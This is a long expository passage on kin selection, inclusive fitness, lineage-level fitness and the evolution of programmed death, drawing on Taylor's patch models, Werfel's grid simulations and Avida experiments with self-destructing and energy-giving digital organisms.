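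Taylor's females live on patches with room for N breeders each. In the simplest version they reproduce asexually. An altruist gives up c offspring and adds b offspring to the patch, shared equally among all N females including herself. The mothers die after breeding. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and the daughters on each patch then compete for its N places. If R is a female's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, her own included, the effect of the act is

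−c + bR − s²(b − c)R

The terms −c + bR are what we would expect from Hamilton's rule, and the rest comes from crowding. The act adds b − c young to the patch. A fraction s of these young stay and displace competitors, and a fraction s of those competitors were also born there.

If N = 10 and s = 0.9, R is about 0.37. Without crowding, the net effect of an act with b = 2 and c = 0.5 would be −0.5 + 0.74 = +0.24. The young it displaces subtract 0.45, so the total is −0.21 and selection opposes the act.

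R itself depends on s and N, since patches with few breeders and little movement contain closer relatives. When Taylor put this dependence into the formula, nearly everything cancelled, and the condition for the act to spread became

b/N > c

Selection favours an altruistic act only if the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds what she loses by it. This holds for any patch size and any rate of movement. In such a population, selection would never favour a death that reduced a breeding female's own number of offspring, however closely related her neighbours were. Avida's grid poses a similar problem, because it holds a fixed number of organisms and a new one usually overwrites a neighbour.

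The outcome changes if the help comes just before the young disperse. Suppose each of the 10 females has 20 young, which help one another before they leave. Taylor found that the condition is still b/N > c, but 200 individuals now share the benefit. A young female who gave up 1 offspring to add 11 to the group would get back only 0.055 offspring herself, but selection would still favour this because dispersal carries the gain to other patches. Researchers have since modelled other ways for indiscriminate helping to evolve in populations that mix slowly.

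Hamilton's rule also holds in these cases if relatedness, r, is measured relative to the neighbours with whom an individual competes, as *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows. *Learning to get along despite struggling to get by* (Ostrowski and Shaulsky, 2009) applies this to the body. Its cells can evolve to die for one another because they are more alike than cells from different bodies, and because bodies compete with each other. If the main competition were among the cells of one body, selection would favour selfish cells.

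### Cheaters and green beards

A cheater benefits from altruism without making the sacrifice itself. Any mutation that disables the altruistic act can produce a cheater. In the group with 80% altruists, an altruist has 1.6 offspring. If one of them stops helping, the group's share of altruists falls to 79% and the new cheater has 1.79 offspring.

Close kinship does not prevent selfish mutations from spreading. In his second paper, Hamilton considered why free-living clones compete at all, since their relatedness should be 1. One of his answers is that a new mutant is unrelated to everyone else at the gene that has changed. A selfish mutation therefore has an immediate advantage even in a clone, and the damage it does as it spreads slows it but does not stop it completely.

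Cheaters do worse when every group starts from a single founder. Each group is then entirely altruistic or entirely selfish, so r is 1. With the same fitness formulas, altruists have 1.8 offspring each and selfish individuals have 1, so a population that starts with equal numbers of both kinds of group is 64% altruistic after one generation. A cheater may still arise inside an altruistic group and prosper there, but its descendants eventually have to found new groups without altruists to exploit. Ostrowski and Shaulsky give this as one reason why so many multicellular organisms develop from one cell. A contagious dog cancer avoids this restriction because its cells pass directly from one dog to another, mostly during mating.

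Altruists could also avoid cheaters by recognising each other. Hamilton imagined a group of linked genes that gave their carriers a visible feature, the ability to perceive it in others, and a particular response to it. Richard Dawkins later named this the green-beard effect, after his example of a gene that makes its carriers grow a green beard and help anyone else who has one.

If all the help reaches other carriers, r is 1 for the green-beard gene, even when the individuals share no recent ancestor. Selection would then favor the suicide that lost the actor 1 offspring and gave the recipients 2. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the general form of Hamilton's rule covers such cases because its r includes associations that do not come from family ties.

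*Kinship, Greenbeards, and Runaway Social Selection* (2011) gives several reasons why biologists expected green beards to be rare. A mutation can separate the marker from the helping, producing a "falsebeard" that attracts help but never gives it. A successful marker also becomes less informative once nearly the whole population has it. And because two individuals may share the green-beard gene and little else, selection on the rest of the genome can favour genes that suppress the favouritism. Even so, biologists have found apparent green beards in yeast, slime moulds, ants and lizards, and researchers have tested green beards in Avida.

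### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Hamilton also used the rule to define inclusive fitness, a quantity that selection tends to increase. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have without any help or harm from its neighbours, plus its effects on the number of offspring others have, with each effect multiplied by r. For over four decades, inclusive fitness theory was the main explanation of eusociality, the way of life of ants, termites and some bees, in which some adults give up much or all of their reproduction to raise the young of others.

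Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, argued mathematically that inclusive fitness theory works only when selection is weak, individuals interact in pairs, and the effects of their acts add up. Where it does work, an ordinary model of natural selection gives the same result, so they saw no reason to use the narrower method. Under the heading "Hamilton's rule almost never holds", they added that even in those cases the quantity that must exceed c/b is usually not relatedness.

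Nowak and colleagues argued on biological grounds that close relatedness is a consequence of eusociality and not its cause. Male ants, bees and wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so full sisters have a relatedness (r) of 3/4 to each other but only 1/2 to their own daughters. Hamilton had suggested that this was why so many of these insects raise sisters instead of daughters. But Nowak and colleagues pointed out that termites and mole rats became eusocial without this system, and that none of the roughly 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and their close relatives became eusocial, although they all have it. They proposed that the decisive step was a nest that took a lot of work to build, was close to food and could be defended, and that the offspring that stayed there would be relatives in any case.

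In one of the many replies, more than 130 authors maintained that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". In another, Liao, Rong and Queller tested the claim about relatedness. Nowak and colleagues had not varied relatedness in their model, so Liao's team made a fraction of the young in each nest unrelated to the queen. When the workers' own genes controlled whether they helped, eusociality evolved more easily at higher relatedness.

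The blog post *The kin selection argument continues, with those denying its importance holding firm* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) recounts the next exchange and sides openly with the critics. Nowak and Benjamin Allen answered that the original claim concerned species whose relatedness was all equally high, so other factors had to determine which became eusocial. They also questioned whether the mixed nests were realistic. Queller, Rong and Liao responded that Hamilton's rule already implies this, since only b and c can make a difference if r is fixed. They added that, by the same reasoning, one could hold the other factors fixed and conclude that only relatedness matters. Their reply seems logically right to me, though it does not settle how much relatedness varied among the ancestors of real social insects.

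Kin selection theory has a mixed record in social insects. *Kinship, Greenbeards, and Runaway Social Selection* counts the sex ratios of ant, bee and wasp colonies among its successes. As the theory predicts, workers that are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers tend to invest more in raising females. The theory also predicts that honeybee workers will prefer to raise full sisters rather than half-sisters as queens, but careful observation has not shown that they do. Perhaps workers cannot tell the two apart, or perhaps favouritism would harm the whole colony.

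van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, argues that both sides of the mathematical dispute were partly right. The classical rule describes acts whose effects are independent of each other. If two individuals achieve more by acting together, the rule needs another term:

rb₁ + [r + (1 − r)z̄]b₂ > c

Here b₁ is the benefit from a partner's help alone, and b₂ is the extra benefit when both help. Suppose driving off a predator takes two individuals, so b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. Let c = 0.5 and r = 0.25. The condition then becomes 0.25 + 0.75z̄ > 0.5, so the gene spreads only if more than a third of the population already carries it.

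The classical rule can still give the right direction of selection here if we recalculate b and c each time the composition of the population changes. Its defenders are therefore correct that it always holds in this form. Van Veelen objects that b and c then no longer describe what the act does. He concludes that biologists should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and instead find out how fitness depends on both partners' behaviour.

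More recently, Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have argued that inclusive fitness cannot explain extreme altruism, such as dying to save siblings, because it leaves out the help an individual receives. They propose a measure that includes this help, which they call "folk inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this measure counts some offspring twice. In the group with 80% altruists, half of an altruist's 1.6 offspring result from the group's help. Those offspring already count towards the inclusive fitness of the individuals that gave the help, so crediting them to the recipient as well would overstate the benefit of altruism. Wild and West add that inclusive fitness removes only the unusual help or harm in an individual's surroundings and keeps the population average, and so can explain extreme altruism.

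These disagreements affect how much anyone can predict from relatedness alone, not whether selection can favour giving up one's own reproduction or life. Nowak and colleagues point out that cooperation may evolve in one population and fail in another with the same relatedness, and Taylor's patches, which come from within inclusive fitness theory, show how. Predicting whether an organism that lives among near-copies of itself will evolve to die for them therefore also requires knowing how many offspring it would still have had, how much its death benefits the others, whether their acts reinforce each other, and where the extra offspring will compete. A later experiment with evolving robots tested Hamilton's rule itself.

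## Lineage selection over many generations: theory and simulations of early death

The examples so far mostly compared one generation with the next. Some traits take much longer to show their full effect, and a type that gains over one generation may lose over a hundred. One reason is that populations grow by multiplication.

### Growth over good and bad years

Suppose good and bad years are equally common. Type A multiplies by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, an average of 1.6. Type B multiplies by 1.5 and 0.9, an average of 1.2. One good year and one bad year multiply A by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and B by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. After ten good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 individuals of type A have dwindled to about 6, while 1,000 of type B have grown to about 20,000.

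The geometric mean is the constant yearly factor that would have given the same result. Over two years it is the square root of the product, about 0.77 for A and 1.16 for B. A lineage grows in the long run only if its geometric mean is above 1. A single year with a factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

If each year is good or bad at random, A's average of 1.6 gives it an expected size after twenty years of about 12,000 times its starting size, but a few very lucky runs of years account for nearly all of that expected size. A grows at all only if at least 12 of the 20 years are good, which has a probability of about 25%. Over a century it needs at least 60 good years, and the probability falls below 3%.

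A lineage can therefore benefit from steadier growth even if its average growth is lower. Biologists call this bet-hedging. The standard example is a desert plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year. Suppose half of all years are wet, a seed that germinates leaves 10 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and dormant seeds always survive.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Average | Geometric mean |
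|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| 44% | 4.96 | 0.56 | 2.76 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.31 |

If every seed germinates, the average number of seeds is highest, but the first dry year wipes out the lineage. A seed that stays dormant through a wet year doesn't produce ten new seeds, but only dormant seeds survive a drought. The geometric mean is highest when about 44% of seeds germinate. As plants produce more seeds, this share approaches the probability of a wet year, which is one half here. In *Q&A: Genetic Lineages*, Masel, Smith and colleagues treat the geometric mean as a property of a lineage because it includes the fitness of all the descendants.

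The geometric mean does not account for the risk that a small lineage dies out by chance. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) cite the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's result that a new mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a small fraction s has a chance of only about 2s of escaping early extinction, so a mutation with a 1% advantage usually disappears. They also simulated plants with dormant seeds in populations of roughly 25 to 80 adults. The share of seeds that germinated evolved to below the value that maximizes the geometric mean, because high germination makes numbers fluctuate more and a small lineage can die out when numbers fall.

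### Whose fitness it is

In *There is no fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer*, Akçay and Van Cleve extend this reasoning to social behaviour, arguing that inclusive fitness is ordinary Darwinian fitness averaged over a gene lineage, and so does not belong only to the individual. Masel and colleagues add that the same method works for genes that change the mutation rate. Such a gene may do nothing for its carrier, and its success depends on the carrier's children and grandchildren. A helping gene's success also depends on the carrier's siblings and cousins, who are alive at the same time.

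Not everyone assigns fitness to the lineage. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that Hamilton defined inclusive fitness as a property of an individual organism, and that David Queller prefers to attach it to a trait. The choice makes little difference to the expected observations, since a calculation for the lineage can give exactly the same expression as one for inclusive fitness. Calculating fitness for the lineage is useful in practice because it encourages researchers to keep counting descendants after the first generation.

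*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* goes further and argues that only a lineage's persistence is fundamental, while its number of members matters only as one way to avoid extinction. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, a laboratory study of evolving groups, similarly measured fitness by counting how many lineages died out during a further life cycle. The experimenters replaced extinct lineages with offspring of surviving ones, and every survivor had the same chance of reproducing. Success therefore depended on survival, which growth rates would not have measured.

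### Survival of the flattest

Copying errors can also cause an individual's success to differ from that of its lineage. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, under identical conditions except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

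The researchers then made the two programs in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower copier lost at low rates but won once the rate was high enough.

The reason is that a fast program whose copies usually fail may leave fewer working descendants than a slow one. Suppose that one program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of mutations are lethal to it, compared with 40% for the slower program. If each copy has U mutations on average, the two programs produce working copies at relative rates of

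fast: 1.5 × e^(−0.8U)  slow: e^(−0.4U)

At half a mutation per copy, the fast program leads 1.01 to 0.82. At one mutation per copy they are almost level, and at two the slow program leads 0.45 to 0.30.

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes lie close together. In Caltech's account of the experiment, the fast copier sits on a high, narrow peak, where most small changes sharply reduce fitness, and the slow copier sits on a lower, flatter one. The phrase "survival of the flattest" comes from this picture. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) later found that genomes under heavy mutation evolved so that their vital instructions depended less on one another, though this often slowed their copying.

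At high mutation rates, predicting the winner from copying speed alone would have given the wrong answer, even though none of these programs sacrifices itself or helps another.

### A simulation in which early death pays

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Programed death is favored by natural selection in spatial systems*, reported that selection can favour a shorter life directly. They described the model more fully in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (2017). It represents consumers that live on a resource, such as herbivores on plants. The world is a grid, usually of 250 by 250 cells, and each cell is empty, contains food, or contains food and one consumer. At each time step:

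- Food spreads into an adjacent empty cell with probability g.
- A consumer places an offspring in an adjacent cell that has food but no consumer, with probability p.
- A consumer uses up its food and dies with probability v, leaving an empty cell.
- A consumer dies of internal causes with probability q, leaving its food behind.

Offspring inherit p and q with small mutations. Like the self-killing instruction in Avida, a higher q shortens its carrier's life, and it does not increase fertility. In this model, fertility does not decline with age and reproduction carries no penalty.

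q settled above zero, rather than falling to zero as one would expect, for every combination of g and v that the researchers tried in the basic model. When g and v were both 0.05, a consumer that died only from running out of food would have lasted 20 steps on average. The evolved consumers had an additional 18% chance of dying at each step, which cut their average life to about four steps.

The researchers also placed single mutants in established populations to see whether their descendants would take over. When only the mutant's lineage could evolve internal mortality, it took over in 1.2% to 2.5% of trials, according to an early version of the longer paper by Werfel and colleagues. Mutants without this ability took over the same populations in less than 0.03% of trials. In 4.5 million attempts at the reverse test, consumers that could not evolve internal mortality never displaced those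 that could.

### Why the grid matters

The result depends on which consumers get the saved food. A consumer that dies early leaves food in its cell, and more food can spread from there. Offspring are born in neighboring cells, so the consumers that benefit are likely to be relatives of the one that died. Consumers that live as long as possible form larger patches and exhaust the food around their own descendants.

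Werfel and colleagues compared this with a well-mixed population, in which any consumer can reach food anywhere. Let R be the share of cells with unoccupied food. A consumer then produces offspring at rate Rp and dies at rate v + q, so the population is steady when

R = (v + q)/p

A mutant spreads if it can maintain itself on less food than the residents leave. With v = 0.05, p = 1 and q = 0.185, the residents leave free food in about 23% of cells. A mutant with q = 0 needs it in only 5%. The mutant multiplies until food falls to that level, and the short-lived residents cannot survive on so little. In the well-mixed simulations, q evolved to zero and p to its maximum of one.

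On the grid, a longer-lived mutant also gains at first. Werfel and colleagues followed the descendants of such mutants through sets of 40,000 trials and found that the advantage could last for dozens or hundreds of generations before the mutant's lineage fell behind. Someone who counted descendants for only ten generations could therefore wrongly conclude that selection favoured longer life. Types with shorter lifespans than the evolved optimum did worse from the start.

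Although the long-lived mutant succeeded early on, populations without internal mortality died out in 8 of the 25 combinations of g and v, even on a grid of four million cells. Food grew slowly in all 8. Populations with internal mortality survived in all 25 combinations.

This differs from Taylor's patches, where crowding cancelled the benefit of helping relatives because each patch had a fixed number of places for breeders. In Werfel's model, the number of consumers an area can support depends on how they have used its food, so restraint can increase that number.

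The companion paper tests many changes to the rules. These are some of the results when g and v are both 0.05:

| Change to the model | Evolved chance of internal death per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.185 |
| Neighbouring consumers can swap places | 0.053 |
| Consumers can move to neighbouring food | 0.032 |
| Food grows at half speed where a consumer is eating it | 0 |
| Food can spread up to five cells | 0 |

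Movement reduces early death because it weakens the link between a consumer's restraint and its relatives' food supply. Abundant food makes restraint unnecessary, but when food could spread five cells and consumers used it up twice as fast, internal mortality evolved again, at 0.11. The effect of sexual reproduction depended mainly on the distance between mates. Internal mortality evolved when mates came from nearby, but not when they came from the whole grid.

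Werfel and colleagues argue that limited movement and limited food are so common in nature that selection for shorter life should be common too. The table gives some reason for caution, because both conditions vary by degree and fairly modest changes can greatly reduce the effect or remove it.

### Earlier models of programmed death

Other researchers had already simulated the evolution of a fixed age of death, but with stronger assumptions. Kowald and Kirkwood (2016) examined these models in *Can aging be programmed?* and rewrote several to find out what produced the result.

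In a 2004 model by Travis, individuals live on a grid and place offspring in empty neighbouring cells. The probability of reproducing falls with age α as γ^(α−1), so with γ = 0.9 a ten-year-old is about 39% as fertile as a one-year-old. A specific age of death evolves because a dying individual makes room for a younger and more fertile relative. If fertility does not fall with age, programmed death does not evolve, as Travis acknowledged. Kowald and Kirkwood object that the model therefore assumes part of the ageing it should explain. The model could still explain why an organism that already declines with age would evolve to die sooner.

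Martins proposed a different benefit in 2011. Shorter generations let useful mutations spread faster, so a type with a shorter life keeps up better with a changing environment. In the model, newborns can fight neighbours for occupied cells, and the fitter contestant is more likely to win. Offspring inherit their parent's fitness with a random change, and every living individual loses a little fitness at each step as the environment changes. A maximum lifespan of about 5.5 steps evolves. In direct competition, a type with a limit of 5 steps drove one with a limit of 50 to extinction, even though hardly any individual lived long enough to reach the limit of 50.

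When Kowald and Kirkwood stopped the environment from changing, the type without an effective age limit won more than 95% of competitions. They then added sexual reproduction, which let offspring inherit a long life from one parent and high fitness from the other. These cheaters benefited from the rapid adaptation that early death had produced without dying early themselves, and the maximum lifespan rose without limit even in a changing environment.

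A revised model by Mitteldorf and Martins dropped the steady loss of fitness, but about 30,000 beneficial mutations still arose in the population at each step. When Kowald and Kirkwood reduced the rate to about one every 30 steps, the ageing type won only 4% of competitions. These tests are strong evidence against faster adaptation as a general explanation of ageing, particularly in animals that reproduce sexually.

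In an earlier model by Mitteldorf and Pepper, epidemics killed every member of a connected patch. Programmed deaths broke large patches into smaller ones, which limited the losses. When Kowald and Kirkwood let individuals move, this separated the patches without killing anyone, and lifespan increased.

### The dispute over programmed ageing

In the nineteenth century, August Weismann proposed that selection sets lifespan directly, because death at a suitable age benefits the species. Most biologists now explain ageing by the weakness of selection late in life. Harmful mutations that act at late ages can accumulate, genes that help early and harm later can spread, and organisms may gain more by spending resources on reproduction than on repair. None of these explanations requires a gene whose function is to kill its carrier. Such a gene would also be vulnerable to cheating by mutants that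 switched it off.

Werfel's simulations partly answer the objection about cheaters. Long-lived mutants arose and did well for a time, but their descendants then faced the food shortage the mutants had caused. Recombination also undermines early death less than in Martins's model, because the main benefit is food left in the neighbourhood rather than a second gene that long-lived offspring could inherit.

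Kowald and Kirkwood reproduced the evolution of internal mortality in Werfel's model but explained it as a way of moving. If two consumers are side by side and the one on the right dies, it leaves food that spreads one cell further to the right. The other consumer's offspring then occupy the vacated cell and the one beyond it, and the parent starves. After these two deaths, the pair has moved one cell to the right.

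To test this explanation, they let q evolve until it settled at about 0.13, then let the distance consumers could move evolve too. Movement increased and q fell to about 0.02. When they fixed the distance at 50 cells, the small remaining value of q depended on the mutation rate, which suggests that it persisted through recurrent mutation rather than selection. They concluded that the model showed ordinary kin selection, in which an early death gives relatives access to food.

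Movement also reduced early death in the companion paper's own tests, although q stayed above zero when consumers moved only short distances. Calling the process kin selection explains why early death evolved rather than showing that it didn't, and this explanation is compatible with Werfel's claim that short-lived lineages leave richer surroundings for their descendants. The remaining disagreement is about how many real organisms move as little as the simulated consumers and depend as much on local food.

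Evidence from predation could help decide this, because in Werfel's model more deaths from outside causes lead to the evolution of fewer deaths from internal causes. Werfel and colleagues cite guppies that evolved under heavy predation and aged more slowly. Kowald and Kirkwood criticise the same pattern in the epidemic model. They call the guppies a lone exception to the evidence that animals in dangerous places age faster, which comes from opossums, water fleas, fruit flies, birds and mammals. Werfel and colleagues reply that predators kill most mainland opossums before anyone can observe how long they would otherwise live. They also say that the fruit flies bred in well-mixed laboratory populations, and they accept that the conventional theories hold in such populations.

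The conventional prediction is uncertain. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age* argues that deaths from external causes do not change selection on ageing if they are equally likely at every age. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* finds that their effect depends on how crowding limits the population. Other theories can therefore allow guppies to live longer under predation, so this result is not strong evidence for programmed death.

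Genetic evidence is also hard to interpret. Kowald and Kirkwood note that screens of many thousands of animals have found mutations that lengthen life but none that abolishes ageing. If ageing were a death programme, a mutation that disabled the programme should abolish it. Werfel and colleagues answer that if early death is advantageous, selection should have built a control system that no single mutation can disable. This could be true, but it makes their theory harder to test, because the failure to find such a mutation would then not count against it.

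The two sides are closer on whether programmed death is possible at all. Kirkwood and Melov allowed in 2011 that selection might favour limiting survival in exceptional circumstances. Skulachev's defence of programmed ageing, *Aging as a particular case of phenoptosis* (2011), welcomed this as a shift in the debate. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) treats programmed death as a basic feature of life and holds that altruistic death can become established when selection among relatives or populations is strong enough. Critics of programmed ageing accept a similar condition but expect organisms to meet it much less often.

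Early death is also different from ageing. In Werfel's basic model, the risk of internal death is the same at every age, so the consumers do not age. In another version, the risk could rise or fall over a lifetime. A rising risk, as in ageing, evolved when newborns started with a 10% risk of death per step, and a falling risk evolved when they started with a 50% risk. Selection in these simulations appears to favour a certain overall amount of death, and whether that takes the form of ageing depends on the risk at birth.

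## Self-destruction and targeted giving in the Avida experiments

In the simulations of early death, a single inherited number set each consumer's risk of dying. In Avida, a program destroys itself only if its genome contains an instruction that kills it, so a copying error must first insert the instruction and selection must then keep it. Researchers have run these experiments since 2004. They have also run a milder version, in which programs give away energy instead of destroying themselves, to find out how accurately help must reach other carriers of the helping gene.

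### Exploding programs and kin-cheaters

In 2004 Sherri Goings, Jeff Clune, Charles Ofria and Robert Pennock described exploding programs modelled on bacteria that burst to release a toxin. A mutation could give a program an instruction with a 5% chance of triggering an explosion each time it ran. The explosion killed the program and unrelated programs nearby but spared its relatives, which then had fewer competitors.

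Exploding did evolve, and *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) reports that this was most likely where programs lived among their relatives. In a well-mixed population, the space that an explosion clears is as likely to go to strangers as to relatives.

The title of the 2004 paper mentions the "rise and fall of kin-cheaters", programs that still receive their relatives' help but give less or none in return. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, explain the rise and fall with a thought experiment. In a large family of programs that help one another, a mutant appears that helps less. Only its closest relatives still identify it as kin and help it. Because it receives more from them than it gives, its descendants gradually replace them. The cheaters' only close kin are then other cheaters, which give little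 help. More distant branches of the family, which still help each other fully, then replace the whole cheating group.

As in the earlier example of two groups, altruism lasts only while new groups without cheaters keep forming. In Avida, mutation and local births produce these groups, so Clune and colleagues argue that this kind of altruism could not last in a well-mixed population.

The same reasoning explains how helping can increase. A mutant that helps more than its relatives is at a disadvantage at first, because it gives them more than it gets back. If its descendants happen to survive for a few generations, they differ so much from the older type that the two no longer count as kin, and the descendants then help only each other.

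### A death that helps relatives

Vostinar and colleagues asked whether a benefit to relatives alone could produce self-destruction in a population that began without it. They fixed every genome at 100 instructions and switched off the usual rewards for logical operations, so a program could gain extra processing speed only from the death of a relative.

Copying errors could insert an instruction for programmed cell death. Each time a program ran this instruction, it had a 5% chance of dying. Its death affected programs up to two cells away in any direction, at most 24 neighbours. In one version, the death made relatives run five times as fast. In the other, it slowed non-relatives to a fifth of their speed, which helped relatives by weakening their competitors. By default, two programs counted as relatives if their genomes differed in at most three of the 100 instructions.

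The change in speed applied to a neighbour's offspring, so a relative that was overwritten by a newborn before dividing gained nothing from the death.

Vostinar and colleagues ran 30 populations under each set of conditions for about 2,000 generations. In the controls, they set the multiplier to one, so a death did not change any organism's speed.

By the end, 12.52% of programs were running the instruction when it helped kin and 7.11% when it harmed non-kin. In the controls the figure was 0.09%, presumably because copying errors kept inserting the instruction and selection kept removing it. Vostinar and colleagues later give 10.32% for the default kin-benefit setting without explaining why it differs from 12.52%, but both figures are more than a hundred times the control figure.

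These percentages count attempts, and each attempt has only a 5% chance of killing the program. If each of the 12.52% ran the instruction once, about one program in 160 would die from it. The low success rate also meets the theory's condition that some carriers of a lethal gene must survive to breed. A program that ran the instruction once before each division would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten attempts.

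The Avida controls differed from Werfel's simulations, where an early death helped relatives simply by leaving food behind. A death in the controls left only an empty cell, which is of little use in Avida because a newborn can take an occupied cell just as easily. At most, the death saved one neighbour from being overwritten. Self-destruction spread in Avida only when the experimenters attached a further benefit to it.

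That benefit was very large. Early in the experiment, each death at the default setting reached an average of 19.67 relatives. Suppose that each relative left half an extra offspring as a result, and that the dead program would have left one more offspring had it survived. Then b is about 10 and c is 1, so by Hamilton's rule the instruction would spread at any relatedness above roughly 0.1. This estimate does not account for the neighbours that the extra offspring displace.

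Vostinar and colleagues conclude that kin selection is sufficient to produce programmed cell death, and their design supports this well. The behaviour could not be left over from an earlier environment, because these populations had none. If the instruction had spread by chance alongside a useful mutation, it should have spread in the controls too.

Self-destruction evolved to higher levels on average when it helped kin than when it harmed non-kin, but less reliably. Under some conditions, every population in which it harmed non-kin evolved at least a little self-destruction, while some populations in which it helped kin evolved none. Vostinar had already written in a doctoral dissertation, *Suicide, Signals, and Symbionts* (Vostinar, 2017), that the harmful version evolves more easily and resists cheaters better.

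### How close a relative has to be

Vostinar and colleagues also varied how many differences two genomes could have and still count as kin. At a limit of zero, only exact clones counted, and at a limit of 100, every program did, since no two genomes could differ in more than 100 places.

| Differences allowed between kin | Programs attempting death when it helps kin | Programs attempting death when it harms non-kin |
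|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

When death helps kin, too narrow a definition of kin denies the benefit to some neighbours that carry the death instruction. With a limit of zero, such a neighbour gets nothing if a copying error has changed any other part of its genome, even a part that does nothing. After 500 updates, or roughly 17 generations, a death helped 7.32 neighbours on average at a limit of zero and 19.67 at a limit of three. The strict limit also held back other improvements, because a program with a useful new mutation no longer counted as kin and lost its family's help, so little variation survived.

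If the definition of a relative is too broad, cheaters also receive help. A single copying error that overwrites the death instruction produces a cheater that differs from its parent in one place. With a limit of zero differences, the cheater is excluded from help immediately. With a limit of three, its lineage can still benefit from relatives' deaths until it accumulates a few more differences. With a limit of 100, it is never excluded. After 2,000 updates, a death helped an average of 4.72 neighbours that lacked the instruction at a limit of three, and 18.31 at a limit of 100.

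The best limit is therefore a compromise between two stages of evolution. Vostinar's dissertation argues that researchers have often confused the origin of cooperation with its maintenance, although different conditions may favour each. In these populations, a fairly broad definition of kin helped the instruction become established, because each death reached more organisms that carried it, while a narrower definition protected the instruction afterwards.

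When death instead harms non-kin, the strictest definition of kin is best at both stages because it exposes the most competitors to harm, including every cheater. After 500 updates, a death slowed an average of 14.23 neighbours at a limit of zero and 0.27 at a limit of three. At a limit of 100, every neighbour counted as kin, so none were harmed.

Surprisingly, final use of the instruction was about the same at limits of zero and three. The early counts may be misleading because few neighbours would have differed by four or more instructions after 17 generations, and more probably did later as the lineages diverged. Use fell to 4.67% at a limit of ten.

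Vostinar and colleagues expect the best limit to depend on the mutation rate, which determines how quickly relatives become hard to distinguish from non-relatives. The dissertation reports that higher mutation rates made both kinds of self-destruction more likely to evolve and last. Larger populations also helped, but only when they were very large.

### Checking for relatives before exploding

An explosion that kills only unrelated programs has no benefit when every neighbour is a relative. Johnson and colleagues tested whether programs would evolve to check their surroundings before exploding. They based the check on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a chemical and use its concentration to estimate how many of their own kind are nearby.

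They added two new instructions that programs could gain by mutation. The first measured what share of the surrounding 5 × 5 block held relatives, again defined as programs with at most three differences. If the share was below a threshold, the instruction stored "true" in one of the program's registers, which are small stores for numbers. The second instruction read a register and, if it held "true", gave the program a 5% chance of exploding.

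The programs still had to evolve a way of using these instructions together. Each program's code set the threshold, and other instructions could overwrite the register. A program that took its reading early in life and used it much later could explode because of strangers that were no longer there. The reading also counted only relatives, so it did not distinguish a stranger from an empty cell.

Both instructions spread. After about 3,000 generations, programs ran the exploding instruction a median of 2 times each and the sensing instruction about once, but ran a neutral instruction, which did nothing, only 0.04 times. The threshold evolved to about 92%. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least one stranger or empty cell nearby, but with 24 neighbours it requires two, since one would still leave 96% of the cells filled by relatives. About 5% of the grid was empty, or roughly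 one cell in each block of 24. Requiring two may therefore have prevented some explosions in response to an ordinary gap.

Johnson and colleagues compared these populations with others whose programs could explode but could not sense relatives. The sensing programs exploded less than half as often, with a median of 0.35 explosions per organism against 0.75. Each of their explosions killed 2.0 competitors on average, compared with 1.2 for the others.

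Sensing also takes processing time, so this alone does not show that it pays. To find out, Johnson and colleagues wrote one program of each type by hand, prevented mutation from adding or removing the relevant instructions, and let the two types compete 30 times from each of three starting points:

| Sensing programs at the start | Competitions won by sensing programs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 30 |
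| 50% | 30 of 30 |
| 95% | 30 of 30 |

Better information gave a clear advantage to a type that was already common, but did not let it spread when rare, probably because each type kills the other. When only one program in 20 can sense, the other type sets off most of the explosions, and the rare type loses a larger share of its members to them. Similarly, under the rule with an extra term for acting together, a gene could spread only if enough of the population already carried it. Johnson and colleagues did not test starting shares between 5% and 50%, so the share needed to win is unknown. They also deliberately kept the penalty for sensing low.

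### Giving to kin and giving to similar programs

Clune and colleagues studied a less extreme form of helping than killing oneself for relatives. A program could give energy to a neighbour up to 100 times in its life. Each program began with 100 units of energy, which set its speed. With each gift, the donor lost 5 units and the recipient gained 50. Other amounts produced similar results as long as the recipient gained at least about three times what the donor lost.

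The programs in these experiments reproduced sexually. When two of them had copied their genomes, Avida swapped a section between the copies. A program's offspring could therefore be quite different from it and might lack the giving instruction. Each experiment consisted of 50 trials, each starting with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce.

In the first experiment, mutations could add an instruction to give to a parent or offspring, another to give to a random neighbour, and a neutral one that had no effect. Programs evolved to give to kin almost 100 times each, the maximum allowed. The final genomes averaged 7.95 copies of the kin instruction and 2.72 of the neutral one.

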